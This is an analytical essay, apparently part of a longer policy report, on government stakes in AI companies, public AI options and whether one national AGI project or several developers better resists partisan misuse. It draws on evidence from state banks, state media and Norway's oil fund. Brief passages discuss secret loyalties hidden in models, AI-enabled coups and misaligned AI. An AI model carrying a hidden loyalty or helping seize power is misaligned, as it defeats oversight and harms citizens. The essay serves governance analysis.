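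Trump has remained interested in a public stake in AI companies but has not committed to one. In June he said that such a stake would be "a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that when TIME asked him about the two developers, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported that officials had discussed placing AI shares in a sovereign wealth fund or in "Trump Accounts", which are savings accounts for children. Using the accounts would be lawful, but it would give families a benefit with one politician's name on it.

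By the start of December, Trump had turned his attention to Nvidia. Officials told the news site Semafor that people should take his interest in a stake seriously, though he had not raised it with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that Nvidia did not need government help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Trump worried that a stake might expose the government to claims of insider trading.

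### Can a government own the companies it regulates?

In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, and that with these deals "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams". Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the president of the American Action Forum, asks who would win a contract if the Pentagon owned part of one supplier and a rival offered a better price.

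The conflict could be severe in AI because the same department may both invest in companies and restrict what they do. The Commerce Department made the Intel investment, and its secretary signed the June 2026 letter that led Anthropic to take two models offline. If the department had owned shares in OpenAI at the time, it would have stood to profit from taking a competitor's models offline. Even if the security concern was real, Anthropic would have had good reason to doubt the decision.

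An ownership stake can also make a government less willing to regulate. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help the company grow. A party that had promised voters a dividend would have even more reason to delay a costly safety rule.

The next party to govern would inherit any shares the government owned. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reported in October that progressives were already considering how to use the government's stakes for their own goals. In an open letter to Congress, Holtz-Eakin and others warn that government ownership could serve "partisan, moral, or philosophical agendas". The signatories come from different parts of the political spectrum, which makes sense, because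 people who trust the current president with the shares might not trust the next one.

A passive, ring-fenced fund like the one Kalash proposes is usually offered as a way to avoid these conflicts. Suspending the fund's votes would stop a governing party from using the shares to appoint directors or change a model's instructions, but the government would still have a financial interest in the company.

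The fund could reduce favouritism by owning the same fraction of every developer. Suppose a contract would add $10 billion to the value of whichever company won it. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would gain $500 million by choosing OpenAI. If it owned 5% of both, it would gain $500 million whichever it chose. Altman's suggestion that all the leading developers contribute therefore seems better than a deal with OpenAI alone, or Trump's habit of negotiating company by company. The government would still have a reason to protect the companies it partly owned from new competitors and to be lenient with the whole industry.

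Sanders also cites Norway's oil fund, but that fund invests only abroad. Norway's government does not regulate most of the companies in it or buy their services for its army. An American AI fund would own companies that the US government regulates and depends on.

More fundamentally, a fund that never votes cannot stop a company from slanting its chatbot or releasing a dangerous model, and Sanders wants public ownership mainly to prevent such things. The public would get some money but hardly any control. That probably protects against partisan use better than giving a party half the votes would, but taxes could raise the money without creating a conflict of interest.

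### A public option

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued for a public option in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024). A transparent agency would run it as a counterweight to systems that reflect their owners' interests. Private companies would have to do better than the public model to keep their customers.

Switzerland has a small working example. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model, and published its weights, training data and methods. An opposition party can therefore check the training data for bias and run its own copy, which no minister can alter or withdraw. These are large advantages over a model that only officials can inspect, although a government website could still run a version different from the published one.

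Apertus was much less capable than the best private models when it came out. Catching up would be expensive. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the big American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Britain's new sovereign AI fund, which supports start-ups, has £500 million, or less than 0.2% of that. A public option with a realistic budget would probably lag behind the best private models. It could therefore give people a neutral source of information, but it would not end the government's dependence on private developers.

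A public chatbot service would also create a new privacy risk. People ask chatbots about their health, their debts and how to vote. If a government department ran the service and kept the conversations, officials could search them for political opponents. A university or an independent trust would be a safer operator, and the safest version would run on people's own devices and keep no central record. The operator's managers should also not depend on a minister for their jobs.

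Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that the government should develop AI in-house so that it does not depend on a few contractors for essential systems. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why this appeals to officials. With a good enough model of its own, the Pentagon would not have needed to negotiate over autonomous weapons or surveillance.

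The term "public AI" covers both models that a government builds for citizens and models that it builds for its own agencies. A model for citizens gives them another source of information. Building one for agencies removes a possible obstacle to misuse, because no outside company can then refuse a government demand or make it public. Agency models would need strong oversight from outside the executive to replace the company's power to refuse.

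### Public computing

In the mildest form of public ownership, the state owns computers and lets others use them. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on public and donated private machines. Europe's "AI factories" offer similar help to companies and universities. The operator of each facility decides who can use the machines, and those users decide what their models do.

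Public computing facilities would give a governing party very little direct control over AI. Its main power would be to decide who gets computing time. The National Science Foundation cancelled hundreds of research grants in April 2025, including many on misinformation, after the administration changed its priorities. A similar decision about computing time could stop a university from testing whether a government chatbot treats political parties alike. Having scientific panels allocate the time and publish their reasons for refusals would make this harder to do quietly.

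Public computing could still help check partisan use. The researchers best placed to find a hidden bias in a government's AI mostly work outside the big companies, and they need powerful computers to test large models. Their access would be more secure if it were spread across facilities under different authorities, such as a state university, a federal laboratory and a foreign partner, because no single government could then cut it off entirely.

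## Has public ownership protected other institutions from partisan use?

Public ownership alone has not protected institutions from partisan use. In several emerging economies, state-owned banks have favoured politically useful borrowers around elections, and Hungary's public television favoured the governing party for years. The BBC and Norway's oil fund have done much better, although politicians have pressured both. Both seem to have benefited from rules on appointments, money and publication, and from politicians who mostly left those rules alone.

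Banks provide the most precise evidence, because every loan leaves a record of who received it and when.

### Lending before elections

Political loans are hard to tell from ordinary ones. Governments set up state banks partly to make loans that private banks won't, so cheap credit for a poor region may be what the bank is for. Lending may also rise in an election year because the economy is growing. Researchers therefore look for a comparison group, such as private banks, that faces the same economic conditions but that politicians have less power to direct.

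In *Politicians and banks*, Dinç (2005) followed the ten largest banks in each of 36 countries from 1994 to 2000. He counted a bank as state-owned if the government controlled at least 20% of it. He measured how much lending changed in election years at each type of bank, then subtracted the private banks' change from the state banks' change. This removes the effect of anything that influences all of a country's banks alike, such as a recession, and any permanent difference between the two types.

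In the 19 emerging markets, the gap came to 5.5% of a bank's assets, or about 11% of its loans. In Dinç's main estimate, more than half of this gap came from private banks slowing their lending. Their loans grew in election years by 3.1% of assets less than usual, while state banks' loans grew by 2.4% of assets more than usual. The split changes with the economic factors he allows for. Private bankers may have been waiting for the election result, but Dinç found no sign that they caught up the year after.

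Dinç found no election effect in the 17 developed economies, but the margin of error leaves room for a gap of about 4% of assets. Many state banks in those countries also belonged to local governments, which have more reason to lend before local elections than national ones. Dinç could not detect that better legal and political institutions explained the difference.

A government may also call an early election because the economy is doing well, which would raise lending in election years without any political interference. Cole (2009), in *Fixing Market Failures or Fixing Elections?*, avoided this problem by using the dates on which India's states were due to vote under the constitution's five-year rule. He tracked farm loans in 412 districts through 32 state elections between 1992 and 1999, and adjusted for rainfall because the weather largely determines how much farmers need to borrow.

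State-owned banks in India lent farmers about 6% more when an election was due. The increase was largest in districts where the last vote had been close, but these districts were not favoured in other years. A programme meant to help struggling districts would not follow the electoral calendar. Between the low point of the electoral cycle and the election year, lending rose by about 8% and overdue loans by about 15%, but the extra credit had no measurable effect on farm output. Kumar found in *Risk Sharing Through Debt* that the extra farm lending also left less credit for manufacturers, who cut production.

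Cole detected no such cycle at private banks, but they lent too little to farmers for him to rule one out.

State politicians in India influenced lending by public banks without any formal authority over them. The state government appointed members of a committee that coordinated the banks' lending and often set targets for it. If a law only barred ministers from managing a public AI developer, they could still influence it by appointing members of the committee that set its priorities.

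### Who gets the loan

Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, studied lending by 85 Italian banks from 1991 to 1995. Many companies in her data borrowed from both a state bank and a private one, so she could compare the interest rates each charged the same company. Where a company used only state banks, she matched it with a company of similar size and the same credit risk in the same industry and region. State banks' interest rates were 0.44 percentage points lower on average.

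A discount like that could simply be industrial policy, so Sapienza also identified the chairperson's party at 36 state banks. Among these, national banks chaired by Christian Democrats charged 0.125 percentage points less in Avellino, where the party had won 52% of the vote, than in Bolzano, where it had won 7%. The difference is €1,250 a year on a loan of €1 million, so the part of the discount that she could tie to party politics was small. She knew how each province had voted but not which party each borrower supported.

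Until 1993, Italy chose the heads of its state banks through a committee on which parties were represented in proportion to their strength in parliament. The committee filled 72 senior posts on one day in October 1992. Among the banks in the sample, the Christian Democrats appointed the chairs of 29 and the Socialists appointed the chairs of nine. Sharing out the appointments stopped any one party from taking them all, but it also gave each party banks of its own. A public AI commission with members from both parties could likewise give each party its own companies if the parties divided them up instead of voting together on each decision.

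In Brazil, a governing party used credit from the national development bank to influence where private companies hired. The president appoints the bank's head and board and can dismiss them at will. In *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks*, Carvalho used employment records from 1995 to 2005 to track hiring by large manufacturers. Companies in industries that the bank favoured expanded their workforces by 6.6% to 10% in states where an ally of the president was about to seek re-election as governor. The effect was concentrated in states where the governor had narrowly won the previous election.

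A local boom does not seem to explain the hiring, because large companies outside the favoured industries in the same states did not do the same, and neither did smaller companies, which depended less on the bank. The bank's lending in the allied governors' states rose by about 27% at the same time. Companies with plants in several states then grew more slowly elsewhere, so the jobs had mostly moved to where they were politically useful. Carvalho also mentions that an opposition governor of São Paulo complained publicly that the bank kept refusing to finance projects in his state.

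State banks can still do good. Barboza, Pessoa and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Learned About the Brazilian Development Bank?*, reviewed 70 papers and concluded that the bank's loans generally increased investment, employment and exports. Two of the four authors worked at the bank, but independent evidence on other state lenders also suggests benefits. Joaquim, Netto and Ornelas (2025) found that when Brazil's commercial state banks unexpectedly expanded their lending, private banks lowered their interest rates and employment grew, though more of the state banks' borrowers defaulted. A public AI developer could likewise give people a good, cheap service while doing favours for the governing party.

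### What carries over from banks to AI

Dinç gives several reasons why state-owned banks tempt politicians more than other state companies do. Outsiders know too little about borrowers to tell whether a loan was made for political reasons, and the cost stays hidden until the loan is due. Banks also deal with the whole economy, whereas a state railway can only offer favours related to rail. General-purpose AI has the same attractions, since an agency could use one model to award grants, choose whom to audit and answer voters' questions.

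Politicians also seem to prefer tools that people watch less closely, and a classified AI system would be harder to watch than a state bank. *Elections and economic cycles* (Economic Research Forum, 2020) found no election cycle in Turkish local government budgets after the AKP, the governing party, came to power in the early 2000s. But state banks' lending to companies followed different cycles in provinces with different political loyalties. Cole notes that overall spending by India's state governments did not rise before elections either, even though farm lending did.

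The Brazilian case is fairly close to what could happen if a government controlled access to AI. Companies there seem to have accepted cheap loans in return for hiring in politically useful places. A government that decided who got computing time or early access to a strong model could ask for similar favours, and companies might value that access more than a cheap loan.

A bank also differs from AI in that it can't read people's messages or argue with them before an election, and every loan costs it money. So the sizes of these effects are almost no help in estimating how much a party could gain from AI.

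Favouritism might also be harder to study in AI than in banking. Researchers proved favouritism at the banks years later from records of loans, jobs and votes. An AI system leaves comparable evidence only if somebody logs its decisions and lets outsiders see the logs. Dinç also needed private banks for comparison, and had to leave India and Taiwan out of his main analysis because the state owned the ten largest banks in each. If a government owned every frontier developer in its country, outsiders would have no private developer there to compare with the public ones.

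Dinç's 20% threshold for state ownership is another reason for caution. OpenAI's proposed 5% stake for the government would have fallen below it, so his study cannot show whether a stake that small has any effect.

### State-owned media

Newspapers and television are closer comparisons than banks when the concern is persuasion. *Who Owns the Media?* (Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues, 2003) traced the owners of the largest newspapers and broadcasters in 97 countries. On average, the state owned about 29% of the leading newspapers and 60% of the leading television stations. Families owned most of the rest.

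Djankov and colleagues compared the theory that governments own media to inform people whom private companies would neglect with the theory that they do it to stay in power. Countries with more state ownership had less press freedom and weaker political rights, even after the study adjusted for income and how autocratic each country was. This supports the second theory. The harm also appeared in countries where the state had no monopoly, so having private rivals may not be enough to make a public AI service safe.

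This test is much less convincing than the ones for banks. Governments that dislike criticism may be more likely to buy newspapers, in which case state ownership would be a result of the problem. The pattern was also weaker for television than for newspapers. Many democracies have a public broadcaster, and the average does not show the large differences between them.

### The BBC and Hungarian public television

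The BBC works under a royal charter, which the government usually renews about every ten years. In Hungary, Fidesz reorganised public broadcasting soon after it won a two-thirds majority in 2010. It moved the broadcasters' staff and property into a state fund called MTVA. The two systems differed in several important ways:

| | BBC under its 2017 charter | Hungarian public media after 2010 |
|---|---|---|
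| Appointments | Ministers choose the chair and four of the other 13 board members. The board chooses the rest, including the director-general. | The prime minister chose the head of the media authority, who also chaired its Media Council and appointed the head of MTVA. |
| Funding | Mostly a licence fee that households pay, at a level ministers usually set for several years | Mostly a grant in the annual state budget |
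| Editorial control | The director-general is editor-in-chief, and the charter guarantees independence. | The law promised independence, but MTVA employed the journalists and made the programmes. |
| Regulator | Ofcom, a separate body | The Media Council, which also supervised MTVA |

In a recording that Radio Free Europe published in 2020, an editor at Hungary's public broadcaster, MTVA, told staff before the 2019 European elections that their institution did not support the opposition and that anyone who objected could leave. During the 2022 election campaign, public television gave the opposition's candidate for prime minister five minutes to present his programme. International election observers concluded that the main public channel had favoured the government.

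Some of Hungary's safeguards were stronger on paper than Britain's. Parliament elected the Media Council's members by a two-thirds vote for nine-year terms. Such rules normally force parties to compromise and protect officials from the next government. But Fidesz had two-thirds of the seats, so it could fill the whole council alone, and the long terms then protected its appointees. The opposition had seats on a separate board of trustees, but MTVA had the money and the staff.

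A public AI developer could have the same fault. Opposition members on its board would be of little use if the prime minister chose the head of another body that employed the engineers and could edit the model's instructions.

The BBC's rules also leave governments a lot of room to apply pressure. In 2015 ministers made the corporation take over the cost of free licences for people over 75, about £750 million a year, in a settlement they negotiated privately within days. In 2022 they froze the licence fee for two years. Richard Sharp, a Conservative donor whom Boris Johnson's government had chosen as chair, resigned in 2023 after an inquiry found that he should have disclosed his part in arranging a loan for Johnson. A British government with an ordinary majority could legally weaken the BBC much further. None has done so, and custom and fear of a public row seem to explain this as much as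 the charter does.

Staff have also resisted government pressure. In 1985 the home secretary, Leon Brittan, asked the BBC not to show a documentary about Northern Ireland that featured a leading Irish republican, and the governors withdrew it. Journalists at the BBC and its commercial rivals went on strike for a day, and the BBC showed the programme that autumn with small changes.

A couple of people could edit a public chatbot's instructions unnoticed, so most of its staff would not get the same chance to object. The nearest equivalent to the strike would be a rule that several people must approve any change to the model's political instructions, with a public record of each version.

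Bias is also easier to spot on television than in a chatbot, because everyone sees the same programme and observers can count the minutes each party gets. A chatbot can give every user a different answer in private. Outsiders could test it with scripted users, as Timoneda did, but they could miss a slant that appeared only for real people in a few closely contested districts. A chatbot can also do things a broadcaster can't, such as look up a benefits claim, so keeping its answers independent of the government would address only part of the risk.

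### Private owners can be captured too

Fidesz relied on private media as well as public broadcasting. *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021) found that Hungarian governments gave extra advertising to private media with friendly owners, and that those media reported less on government corruption.

A government might advertise in a newspaper because its supporters read it, and a conservative owner might go easy on a conservative government out of conviction. To account for this, Szeidl and Szucs looked at sudden changes, such as the sale of a newspaper or a quarrel between its owner and the government. Lajos Simicska, a media owner and old ally of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, fell out with him publicly in February 2015. State advertising soon moved away from Simicska's outlets, although their readers could hardly have changed that quickly, and the outlets began to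 report more on corruption.

In late 2018 the private owners of more than 400 pro-government outlets donated them to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review by declaring it of national strategic importance. The state did not own the foundation, so a law against government ownership of the media would not have stopped the transfer.

Banking has a similar problem. *The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) examined large private banks, about a quarter of which failed within seven years, in 21 emerging markets. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. Private banks got more time because their collapse would have embarrassed the party in office. Dinç points out that such influence over private banks would make his estimate for state banks too low, since it narrows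 the gap between state and private banks.

This part of the record applies fairly directly to AI, because American agencies buy from AI developers much as the Hungarian state bought advertising. But researchers can read old newspapers in archives, while there may be no public copy of a chatbot's old answers.

The Hungarian method could still work. Researchers could ask every major chatbot the same political questions each week, save the answers, and check whether they shift when a developer wins a government contract or its owner quarrels with the president. A shift alone would not prove a trade between the developer and the government, since developers often change their models, but a shift that appeared only in answers about the government would be suspicious.

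### State companies in general

*State-Owned Enterprises and Corruption*, a 2018 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed 347 board members and executives at 213 state-owned companies in 34 countries. About 42% of respondents reported corruption or other irregular practices in their company during the previous three years. The figure covers everything from theft to broken purchasing rules, so it does not measure partisan use specifically, and the survey included no private companies for comparison.

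The OECD has also warned that state-owned companies "remain vulnerable to being used as conduits for political finance, patronage" and personal enrichment. R Street, a free-market think tank that opposes any government stake in AI companies, quotes this warning as a reason to reject public ownership. But the OECD itself accepts that states will own companies, and in its guidelines it recommends ways to limit political interference. The part of government that holds the shares should be separate from the part that regulates the industry, boards should choose chief executives and run the company without daily instructions from ministers, and state companies should not finance political activity.

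The American government's recent investments depart from some of this advice. R Street reports that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Politicians were directing a business decision, though not clearly for partisan ends, since any government might want to save the jobs. R Street worries that officials with similar influence over an AI company would use it to control what its models tell people. They would have to override the company's managers to do so, and others could at least point to that as a breach of the OECD's rules.

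### Norway's oil fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is worth about $2 trillion and has largely avoided partisan use. Several limits work together to protect it. Parliament passed the law that governs the fund, the finance ministry sets its investment mandate, and a division of the central bank chooses the investments. The fund may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in a listed company, and usually holds much less. Since 2001, the main parties have also accepted a guideline that governments should spend only the fund's expected long-term return, now estimated at 3% a year.

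Probably the most important limit is that the fund invests only abroad, so a Norwegian minister can't use it to save a factory in a marginal constituency or reward a friendly newspaper owner. The fund also publishes its holdings, and since 2021 it has announced how it will vote five days before each company's annual meeting, so anyone who suspected a political vote could ask about it before the meeting.

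These limits have not kept politics out entirely. In August 2025, a few weeks before a national election, Norwegian newspapers reported that the fund owned shares in an Israeli company that serviced fighter-jet engines. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, asked for a review, and the fund soon sold its shares in 11 Israeli companies. This looks more like a response to public anger than an attempt to harm a rival party, and it happened openly.

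An American fund for AI shares could copy Norway's cap on voting shares, separate managers and advance notice of votes. But Norway's arrangement works partly because the fund has little control over any company. It therefore can't show that a public owner with real power over a chatbot would not interfere with the chatbot's answers.

Even at that distance, ownership has affected Norwegian policy. In November 2025 parliament suspended the system in which an ethics council recommends companies for the fund to exclude, while the government reviewed the rules. Stoltenberg had warned that applying the rules strictly might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, which had earned Norway a lot of money.

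## Is one national AI project safer than several developers?

A single national project would probably make partisan use of AI easier, because few people outside it would have the skill to recognise and prove abuse. With several developers, officials can ask another company if one refuses. Several developers are therefore better at exposing an improper request than at blocking it, and they may do neither if the government can put the same pressure on all of them.

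A single project has had some official support. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

### What merging the developers would change

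A researcher at Google can test an OpenAI model, knows enough to recognise a suspicious result, and works for a company that might gain from publishing it. If the government merged the developers, most people with that knowledge would have to accuse their own employer to report such a result. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that this would probably make it easier to build a secret loyalty into an AI without anyone noticing.

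Outsiders would also have less access to strong AI. Companies that compete for customers have a reason to sell their best models early and cheaply, but a single project could keep its best model to itself without losing business to a rival. This could create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

Forethought also expects a single project to have closer ties to the executive, because the president can pay much more attention to one project than to five. The project would get more help from the government, and the two would become less independent of each other.

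Katzke and Futerman point out that people who want to race China on AI usually assume the winner's AI could overpower a foreign army. If so, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over everyone else at home, and could stage a coup much more easily. This danger depends on AI becoming that powerful, but anyone who supports a national project in order to win the race has to accept the danger too.

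A race would also encourage secrecy. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and they learned very little about it. Vice President Harry Truman found out only after President Roosevelt died.

### Would it reduce racing and theft?

The main argument for merging AI developers into one project is that competing developers may neglect safety to stay ahead. Forethought accepts that a single project would reduce this pressure but doubts it would help much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and the government could regulate several companies instead of merging them. Rivalry can also improve safety when companies examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look more responsible.

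The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might give the United States a longer lead, which could allow it to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. Leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to explain a pause.

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew bigger than the separate companies put together, it could have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought, which admits it lacks expertise here, sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several companies.

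The paper concludes that merging would be "probably net bad", with a lot of uncertainty. That conclusion might change if a single project were the only way to keep models from being stolen, if regulation failed to slow the domestic race, or if China lacked the chips to respond. Much also depends on how people rank the dangers. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Somebody who put it at 50% might accept a greater risk of political abuse in return for slower and more careful development.

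If the only concern is partisan use, the case against merging is stronger than this verdict suggests. Nearly all the possible benefits concern accidents, theft and foreign rivals, while most of the drawbacks would make it harder to catch a government that misused AI at home.

### The case for putting governments in charge

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also makes a good case for a government-led project if AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. The reason is that nobody designed corporate governance to control political power, or has tested whether it can. A chief executive could deceive the board, collude with it, or ignore it once the AI was powerful enough. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to the largest shareholders, who are probably a small part of society.

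Forethought adds that a government would probably step in anyway if a company came close to having this much power. A takeover planned in advance, with other countries involved, would be better than a rushed one.

The criticism of companies is convincing, but a private developer faces a strong restraint that a state project lacks. Forethought also says that a company is less likely than a government project to become a world government, because the company's own state has far more force and can take control of it.

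Forethought's solution is to have several democracies run the project together, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It claims only that the world-government scenario makes this arrangement more attractive, not that the arrangement is the best overall. This is consistent with its earlier conclusion against merging, which considered a much wider range of outcomes.

### Bostrom's widely owned companies

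Bostrom would keep development in private hands but spread ownership much more widely. Under his "open global investment" model, people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in one or more AGI companies. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. A company could refuse to build something, or the government could forbid it, which Bostrom calls a kind of "dual veto".

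He argues that this would also be fairer than nationalization, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone owns the same amount to nearly 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a Gini of about 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalized AGI and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it. The Gini would be

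1 − 0.042 = 0.958,

which is more unequal. But this comparison is of little use for judging partisan abuse within the United States. Among Americans, equal stakes would have a Gini of zero, while the richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares, on the figure Bostrom cites.

A company can also be widely owned but controlled by a few people. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000 votes each, some of which could go to founders. If the founders held one special share for every 99 ordinary ones, they would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%, while owning 1% of the company. Bostrom says that his numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but current founders have good reason to prefer an arrangement that keeps them in control.

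The double veto is most useful when the company and the government disagree. A firm government promise not to seize the company would make it safer for managers to refuse an improper request, but if investors doubted the promise, they might want managers who stayed on good terms with the governing party. Bostrom expects that very fast progress could require unusually close cooperation between the company and the government, which would make it harder for either to check the other.

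Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, but he notes that when one company declines to make a harmful product, a competitor may make it instead. Anyone who wants developers to have a real say in how AI is used therefore has a reason to prefer very few developers.

### How much do extra developers help?

A simple calculation shows both effects. Suppose an official wants a developer to search the tax returns of one party's donors for mistakes. Each developer refuses with probability 0.5 and exposes the request with probability 0.2, regardless of what the others do. With n developers, the chances are:

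- All of them refuse: 0.5ⁿ
- At least one exposes the request: 1 − 0.8ⁿ

A single developer refuses the official 50% of the time and exposes the official 20% of the time. With four developers, all of them refuse only 6.25% of the time, but the chance that at least one exposes the official rises to 59%.

The 59% figure applies if the official asks all four developers. A more careful official would ask one at a time and stop at the first yes, so fewer people would hear about the plan. The table also gives the chance that the official gets help without being exposed, assuming a developer is equally likely to expose the request whether it refuses or agrees.

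| | All refuse | Somebody exposes the request | The official gets help in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Four developers, asked at once | 6.25% | 59% | 38% |
| Four developers, asked one at a time | 6.25% | 32% | 65% |

With these numbers, four developers barely help if the official asks them all, and they make secret abuse much more likely if the official can shop around quietly. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring the government to notify every approved supplier when it asks any of them for help with sensitive work, such as selecting people for investigation. Each supplier could then object, as if the official had asked them all.

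The least realistic assumption is that developers decide independently. One department can threaten them all with export controls, and several may rent computers from the same cloud company. Suppose this pressure cut each developer's chance of refusing to 0.2 and its chance of exposing the request to 0.05. All four would refuse only 0.16% of the time. Even if the official asked all four, the chance that at least one would expose the request would be 19%, slightly lower than for a single developer that felt free to speak. If a secrecy order silenced them all, having several developers might not make exposure any more likely.

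Nobody knows the probabilities. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits the general pattern, since other companies were willing to replace Anthropic but the public still learned what the military had asked for. However, Anthropic was objecting to an official policy, and a secret request to spy on the opposition might be much harder to discover.

The calculation also favors a national project by assuming that it would be as independent as each of the four companies. If the project's managers owed their jobs to the president, they might refuse only 10% of requests and expose 5%. The official would then get secret help about 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95). That is considerably worse than with four independent companies, even when the official asks them one by one.

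Exposure deters a governing party only if the party expects voters, legislators or courts to punish it. A party that expected no punishment would care only about finding a developer willing to help. A single, truly independent developer would then be a better safeguard than four, because if it refused, the party would have no other developer to ask.

### What rival armies suggest

Rulers have long divided their armed forces to protect themselves from coups. They set up presidential guards, militarized police and other forces outside the army's command, which political scientists call counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d'état* that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but doesn't make them less common. Her later book covers security forces in 110 countries over fifty years.

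De Bruin also looked closely at 16 coup attempts, of which 12 failed. The willingness of some soldiers to resist seems to have mattered more than the difficulty plotters can have in coordinating with several forces. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she argues that members of a rival force have a reason to resist because a new regime might demote or disband them. AI developers could have a similar motive to expose a competitor that was helping a party to entrench itself, if they expected the party to close them or merge them into that competitor. Staff in a single national project would lack this motive because they would have no rival company to protect.

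Dividing armed force has risks, however. De Bruin found that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt the following year. The increase was clear for new militias and intelligence services, but not for presidential guards or militarized police. A rival armed force also makes a coup more likely to turn into a civil war. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but another in 1965 led to war.

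The new forces may not cause the extra attempts. Rulers may create these forces because they already expect a coup, and according to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin could not rule this out. Powell found in a dissertation that protective measures of this kind prevent coups, but that authoritarian leaders who rely on them heavily while at high risk of a coup are more likely to face an insurgency. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was less impressed by counterbalancing and wanted to see whether De Bruin's results held up with other ways of measuring it.

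De Bruin's book on coups offers limited lessons for partisan use of AI. She explains in *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) that the book is about traditional military coups in countries where norms against them are weaker than in the United States. It does not cover self-coups, in which leaders seize more power for themselves. Self-coups are much closer to partisan use of AI, because in both cases the person in charge is the one who needs restraining.

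Counterbalancing could make partisan use of AI easier. Rulers create rival security forces to protect themselves, and a president could similarly set up a loyal public developer alongside the private ones. There would be more developers, but the president would depend less on those that might refuse partisan requests. Dividing control of AI protects the opposition only if the developers answer to different people.

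AI companies have no troops, so the risk of civil war does not carry over directly either. It would become more relevant if rival AI systems ran different parts of the army. For now, a plan to merge the companies or set up a state competitor is more likely to lead existing developers to lobby against it or rush out new models before it takes effect.

### Public, private and open developers side by side

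A mixture of developers might be harder to pressure all at once. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes such a mixture as part of a broader theory of separation of powers, which seeks to balance power among four "societal actors": people, the state, enterprises and some AI systems. Each should be able to check the others' power, whether it comes from money, information, public opinion, legal authority or physical force. For instance, voters can remove a government, and a government can regulate a company.

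Under one definition, an AI system is an actor when other institutions have to respond to its decisions and can't easily get around it. The system need not be conscious. One example given is British software that wrongly flagged about 200,000 benefit claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no real way to contest the result because staff relied on the software too.

Treating AI as a fourth actor is not much help against partisan use. A model that follows the governing party's instructions strengthens the state and, like a loyal police force, is not a separate check on it. The ways in which Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest AI can check the state include spreading misinformation and moving too fast for regulators, which are poor safeguards. Their theory is more useful for asking who could still object. If the state takes over the developers, it absorbs one of the actors that might have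 restrained it.

One practical proposal is to have open-source, public and private developers compete with each other. A government can threaten to cancel a private company's contracts and can replace a public developer's managers, but it can't easily take back an open model that the opposition has already copied, so the same pressure is less likely to work on all three. But nobody can recall an open model from criminals or hostile states either, so developers may have to delay releasing open models with the most dangerous capabilities.

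Forethought suggests a different mixture, in which a central project does only the safety testing and the pre-training, which is the expensive first stage of building a model. The project would have to give private companies models nearly as good as its best, and the companies would adapt them and compete to sell them. This would keep the riskiest work in one place and let outsiders examine the results. But every company would depend on the same original model, so a secret loyalty added during pre-training might survive in all their products.

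The central project could also hold back its newest model. Forethought proposes that a private company that gets far ahead should have to sell other developers any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing (computing adjusted for better methods) used for its best one. The same rule could apply to the central project. At the rates of progress Barnett cites, better methods alone would take between seven months and two years to close a tenfold gap, and even seven months could cover most of an election campaign.

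Another option is to keep several developers but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. This would preserve the rivals who might expose abuse, but a party that controlled the central body could hold back a developer it disliked.

### What should a national project's charter require?

Forethought thinks that the choice between one national project and several developers matters less than doing either one well. If a government creates a single project, its charter could forbid it to lobby, buy adverts or invest in media companies, and could limit its right to make money and its ties to the executive. The charter could also require the project to be open about its models' capabilities and risks.

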